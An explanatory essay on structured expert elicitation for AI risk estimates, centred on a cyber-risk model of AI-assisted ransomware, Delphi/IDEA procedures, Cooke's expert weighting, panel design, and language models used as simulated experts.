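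The trial's result changed opinion less than the first panel had expected the test score to. Of the 65 people who answered the second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, which seems reasonable given that the trial couldn't rule out a doubling of the success rate.

**Probabilities should come from several people with a tested record.** Superforecasters are an obvious choice because their predictions have already been scored, but a domain expert with an equally good record is just as suitable. The tournament results suggest showing them the relevant trend before they answer, especially for questions about AI, and using the median of their forecasts. The trend gives superforecasters a reason to expect change, and the median reduces the effect of any one person's mistake. Organisers commonly do roughly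 the reverse, asking the most eminent specialist for a number and a generalist for comments.

Someone forecasting a repeat of the trial with newer models could start from the 6.6% success rate without AI and the wide range around it. Laboratory instructors could say which steps stop most beginners, and people who test models could say which of those steps AI now helps with. Superforecasters would get all of this in writing and estimate each task separately before giving an overall probability. A virologist could then correct any factual errors in their reasons, and the superforecasters could forecast again.

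## A cyber-risk model built on nine experts' estimates

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used structured elicitation to estimate how much more cyberattacks would cost if attackers had better AI. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, led the project. The forecasters who predicted the laboratory trial could later compare their answers with its result, but nobody will run such a trial for AI-assisted crime, because it would mean giving AI to randomly chosen hackers and counting their victims.

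### Four factors and two benchmarks

The model covers nine scenarios, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each uses the same calculation:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

One scenario concerns ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, in which software locks a company's files until the company pays. The modellers assume that without AI, ten criminal groups would each make 200 attempts a year, 6.4% of attempts would succeed, and each success would cause about $0.8 million in damage, for a total of $102 million a year. They get the 6.4% by multiplying the chances of success at each of an attack's several steps, because every step must succeed.

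These baseline figures come from police, government agencies and security companies, whose data often conflict. The average payment in the survey behind the model's ransom figure is about four times as high as another firm's. The survey's average may be too high because companies reported on their most serious attack. Estimates of the share of victims who pay also differ, from about 30% in two sources to at least 56% in the survey. But using 56% would raise the estimated damage per attack by only 18%, because most of the cost is recovery, not ransom.

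To add AI to the model, the modellers linked each factor to one of two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench consists of 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to report. The modellers ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty, so they could ask what value a factor would take if attackers had an AI that could solve a given task and every easier one.

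No dataset can answer that question, since none records both the benchmark score of the AI a criminal used and the number of victims. Controlled trials are expensive, can't include state hackers and only cover AI that already exists. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that the nuclear industry also uses expert judgement where it lacks historical data.

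Some of the model's links to benchmarks are weak. The modellers tied success in extorting money to Cybench because it includes cryptography puzzles, although they say neither of their benchmarks is ideal for ransom negotiations. An expert estimating that success has to guess how well an AI that is good at puzzles would negotiate.

### One factor through the IDEA procedure

The modellers used IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), a variant of the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. In IDEA, the experts talk to each other between two rounds of private answers, and they don't have to reach agreement. One example is their estimate of the number of criminal groups in the ransomware scenario, where the baseline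 is ten.

During the *investigate* stage, each expert read about five BountyBench tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, the expert gave four numbers and a written reason. An answer might look like this (the numbers are invented):

- lowest plausible number of groups: 12
- highest plausible number: 80
- best guess: 30
- confidence that the true number lies between 12 and 80: 80%

Asking for the confidence separately is meant to reduce overconfidence, because people asked for a 90% range tend to make it too narrow. It also lets the modellers interpret identical ranges differently. If the tails are equally likely, 12 is the 10th percentile for this expert but would be the 25th for someone who gave the same range with 50% confidence.

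Superforecasters then ran an online meeting where the experts discussed their answers. Some argued that technical skill isn't what keeps people out of the ransomware business. Ransomware suppliers choose whom they work with, and one had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to manage without a supplier, though victims may not take an unknown group's threats seriously. Another claim was that existing groups might switch to smaller companies. The experts therefore had to consider both the number of new criminals and the number of existing ones who change targets. A forecaster could have asked about these separately.

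Each expert then made a second private estimate. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that the median for the hardest task was 30 groups, three times the baseline.

To aggregate the answers, the modellers fitted probability distributions to each expert's numbers. A computer then picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplied the values. Repeating this many times gave a range for the total loss. Every expert had the same weight, and an expert who was pessimistic about every factor produced consistently high totals.

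However, the model leaves out links between a single expert's estimates, such as higher profits attracting more attacks. A comment on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends this kind of simplification on the grounds that experts would otherwise have to estimate even more numbers. But leaving out these links can make the final range too narrow, because errors in the same direction widen the range of a product more than independent errors do.

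### Fifty estimates from each expert

The modellers approached 43 cybersecurity experts with a track record in the field or experience of similar studies. Nine agreed to take part, a group the modellers describe as a convenience sample. The ransomware scenario alone had ten factors and five difficulty levels, so each expert had to make 50 estimates. Each estimate required four numbers in each of two rounds, so each expert had to provide 400 numbers and explain their reasons.

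This seems to have been too much. Lorenz and Fritz, who analysed the experts' written reasons, found that 13% of the cells were blank. One expert gave a value a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same estimate for every difficulty level of one factor. The modellers had no human estimates of AI's effect for the other eight scenarios, so they used a language model to simulate the experts, and one human expert reviewed its answers.

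Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked much less of experts in an earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They spent two hours on a single factor, the chance that a criminal group succeeds in creating malicious software. Of the 20 experts they invited, seven answered every question, and they excluded two of those seven for misunderstanding what was asked. The participants discussed the same materials in two groups. One group came to see the hardest puzzles as close to real criminal work, while the other thought real work was much messier. The groups' average estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points.

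Agreement within a group is therefore weak evidence that its answer is right, because the members have heard the same arguments. Splitting a panel in two takes almost no extra work and shows how much the result depends on who spoke. The pilot's participants also noticed that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty made them want to raise their estimate each time. A random order would avoid this, though experts might then contradict themselves more often.

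### Results that span a factor of 100 or more

For the ransomware scenario, the published table of losses uses the simulated experts' estimates:

| AI that attackers have | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best available in October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Able to solve every benchmark task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

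The upper end is about 200 times the lower end in the first row and 96 times in the second. The human experts expected AI to increase losses much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases over ten times more. So the choice of respondents affects the estimates here at least as much as the difference between the two levels of AI.

Across all nine scenarios, the model shows higher expected losses with the AI of October 2025 in seven and lower losses in two, large-company ransomware and state espionage. The simulated experts gave a reason for the decreases, that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the effect comes from the arithmetic. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the model calculates the mean as:

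mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline range is 5 to 60 attackers, with 10 most likely, which gives a mean of 17.5. If a simulated expert keeps 10 as the most likely number but narrows the range to 8 to 14, the mean falls to 10.3 and expected losses drop by 41%, even though nobody has said that AI deters attackers. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline.

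Murray and colleagues list many other limits. Attackers rarely publish their failures, so the baseline success rates are uncertain. The model leaves out improvements in defence and assumes that attackers can get around an AI's safeguards. It also handles rare, extremely expensive attacks poorly, because people find it hard to account for them when estimating an average. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but hope that publishing them will help experts see exactly where they disagree. That seems reasonable, since every input to the model is visible.

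### Giving better-calibrated experts more weight

The cyber model weights all nine experts equally because it has no measure of their accuracy. The modellers checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they arguably should. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. But this measures how experts respond to disagreement, not how accurate they are, since the whole group could be wrong.

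Roger Cooke's classical model, described in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), weights experts by how well they answer seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. Experts answer these alongside the real questions, typically giving a median and a 90% range for each. An expert's weight is the product of two scores. Calibration measures how plausible the expert's results would be if their stated probabilities were right, and information measures how narrow their ranges are. Experts with very poor calibration can get zero weight, so nobody gains by giving narrow ranges that are usually wrong.

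Suppose an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth for only four of ten seed questions. If the expert were well calibrated and the questions independent, the chance of doing that badly would be:

Σ C(10, k) × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1¹⁰⁻ᵏ for k = 0 to 4 ≈ 0.00015

That is 0.015%, or about one in 6,800, so the ranges are almost certainly too narrow. Cooke's full score also depends on whether the answers fall above or below the expert's medians. The score might be about 0.002 for this expert and 0.7 for one with nine hits out of ten. If their ranges were equally informative, the second expert would get several hundred times as much weight.

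Ten questions are too few to detect milder overconfidence reliably. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time has a 38% chance of capturing it on eight or more of the ten. Large differences in weight may therefore partly reflect luck.

The best evidence for weighting comes from Colson and Cooke's *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017). In each of 33 studies, they set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Weighted combinations beat equal weights in 26 studies on a score that combines calibration and information, but the advantage came from narrower ranges. Calibration alone was somewhat worse than with equal weights. An earlier critique, Clemen's *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method* (2008), found no significant advantage in 14 studies. Clemen tested the weights by leaving out one seed question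 at a time. Cooke considers this method biased against weighting because leaving out a question raises the weight of the experts who got it wrong.

Weighting may also make little difference to the result. Lorenz and Fritz revisit a study that used Cooke's method with 22 experts to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 under high warming, the weighted median was close to the equally weighted one. Forecasters have more reason to use seed questions when they must report a range than when they need only a central estimate, where the gain may be small.

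Good seed questions about AI are hard to write:

- The experts mustn't know the answers. Companies and testers publish AI results quickly, and specialists tend to remember the important ones.

- The questions must test the same kind of judgement as the real ones. Someone who can predict a new model's Cybench score knows about AI, but may know little about how criminal groups recruit.

- The answers shouldn't all depend on the same event. The 12 questions in the laboratory trial tested forecasters on a single experiment, so someone who misjudged the novices could get most of them wrong for one reason.

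For the ransomware scenario, an organiser could draw seed questions from unpublished test results and from police or insurance figures due out within a few months. Questions about past changes, such as how many groups appeared after criminals leaked a ransomware program, would be closer to what the experts are asked to forecast. Even these couldn't show which experts are best at judging the effect of AI that doesn't exist yet. Without good seed questions, weighting the experts equally is a reasonable default.

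### How many experts, and when to convene them

Knol and colleagues' *The Use of Expert Elicitation in Environmental Health Impact Assessment* (2010) reports that practitioners think a panel needs at least six experts and benefits less from each one added beyond 12. The cyber model's panel of nine is within that range. According to the pilot for the model, discussion groups of more than five people tend not to use everyone's opinion, so a panel of nine should probably split into smaller groups for discussion.

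Who is on the panel matters more than adding a few members. By the formula for dependent sources, nine experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 provide as much information as 2.6 independent experts, and 18 provide only as much as 3.0. Reducing the correlation to 0.1 would raise the figure for nine experts to 5. For ransomware, that could mean including a police investigator, an insurer, someone who negotiates with criminals and an AI tester instead of drawing all nine from security companies.

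Much larger panels suit simpler questions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks. A panel that size can show how opinion varies across a field, but few of its members could give a well-founded estimate of the number of ransomware groups.

Organisers should also publish the experts' interests, as public bodies such as the European Food Safety Authority do for their scientific advisers. A security company can benefit from high estimates of cyber risk, and an AI company from low ones. Organisers should disclose any involvement in the project too, because people who help to design a model may share its assumptions. Of the nine pilot participants who agreed to be named, one was an author of the pilot paper and three others later co-authored the larger study. This overlap isn't improper,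 particularly in a field with so few specialists.

A full panel is slow and expensive. A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, according to Lorenz and Fritz, and experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. If each of the 50 ransomware estimates took ten minutes in the first round and five in the second, an expert would need 12.5 hours. At $300 an hour, nine experts would cost about $34,000, while five one-hour conversations would cost $1,500.

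Interviews are better than a panel while the forecaster is still working out what to ask. The pilot's experts wanted to know how well the victim was defended, how long the attackers had, and whether the AI could solve a task every time or only once. A few interviews could have settled these points before anyone gave an estimate. A panel is worth paying for when the definitions are clear, no data exist, and a costly decision depends on both the estimate and its range.

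Even then, the panel should answer as few questions as possible. All four factors in the cyber model contribute about equally to the uncertainty, so a forecaster can't narrow the questions to the factors that contribute most. If the factors' errors are independent, learning one factor exactly would narrow the range on a logarithmic scale by only 13%, since √0.75 is 0.87. Using two difficulty levels instead of five would save more effort, because it would cut the 50 estimates to 20 and leave the experts time to think about each.

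### Language models in place of experts

A language model can answer all 50 questions in minutes. Lorenz and Fritz gave five copies of a model different roles, such as malware analyst and threat intelligence analyst. Another copy summarised the first answers, and the five then revised their answers. Repeating the cyber model's elicitation this way took 11 minutes and cost $11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, or $76 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

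The researchers first tested the method on questions with known answers. They hid one AI system's score on a hacking benchmark, showed the simulated experts the other systems' scores and asked them to estimate the missing one. On three benchmarks, the two models' average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, while guessing the average of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. Memory doesn't seem to explain the models' accuracy, because they did much worse on Cybench when they had to recall scores without seeing the others.

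This is good evidence that language models can estimate a benchmark score from similar scores. It is much weaker evidence that they can estimate how criminals will behave, for which there is no table of comparable cases. Even on the easier problem, the simulated experts' ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz asked for plausible ranges, not 90% ranges, so these percentages aren't calibration scores in Cooke's sense, but a forecaster still shouldn't treat the ranges as confidence intervals.

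Comparisons with people give similar results. In the cyber model's own test, probability estimates from simulated experts based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 were within 6% of the human estimates on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less harm from an AI that could solve harder tasks, which makes no sense, since that AI could also solve all the easier ones.

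Lorenz and Fritz found that the gap can go either way. These are the median answers in the ransomware scenario for an AI that can solve the hardest task:

| | Criminal groups | Attempts per group per year | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,370 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

Multiplying medians gives only a rough guide, because it ignores how each expert's answers are related. Still, switching from one company's model to the other's multiplies the number of attacks by 19. No fixed correction would work, because simulated experts gave lower estimates than people in one study and much higher estimates in part of the other.

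Copies of one model are also much more alike than nine people are. In the first round, answers from the same model playing different roles differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while answers from different models playing the same role differed by 4.8. After the discussion, these differences were 0.5 and 4.4 points. The copies were trained on the same text and tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is little evidence of accuracy. Even models from different companies were probably trained on many of the same security reports.

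One mistake shows how this happens. The briefing gave an average ransom of $550,000 among victims who pay, and said that 30% pay. The human experts understood that the question was meant to be about the $550,000, but with each model, four of the five simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The fifth copy of Opus 4.1 understood the question and estimated $575,000, but lowered its estimate to $275,000 after reading that it was an outlier. Clearer wording fixed the problem for both models.

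That suggests simulated experts are useful for testing a questionnaire before people spend hours on it. They can also show how an estimate changes when new evidence arrives. When Lorenz and Fritz gave GPT-5.1 recent observations of the ice sheets, its estimates of sea-level rise fell by 11% to 28%. Reconvening the original panel would have taken months.

Simulated experts are much less convincing as the only source of a number, and eight of the cyber model's nine scenarios depend on a single language model playing five roles. Lorenz and Fritz also have a stake in the method, and Fritz co-authored the cyber model, so a test by an unconnected group would be useful. A forecaster who has to use simulated experts should run models from several companies, keep the answers they gave before any discussion and report how much their estimates differ. If the estimates differ by a factor of 19, the forecaster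 should consult people who know the subject.
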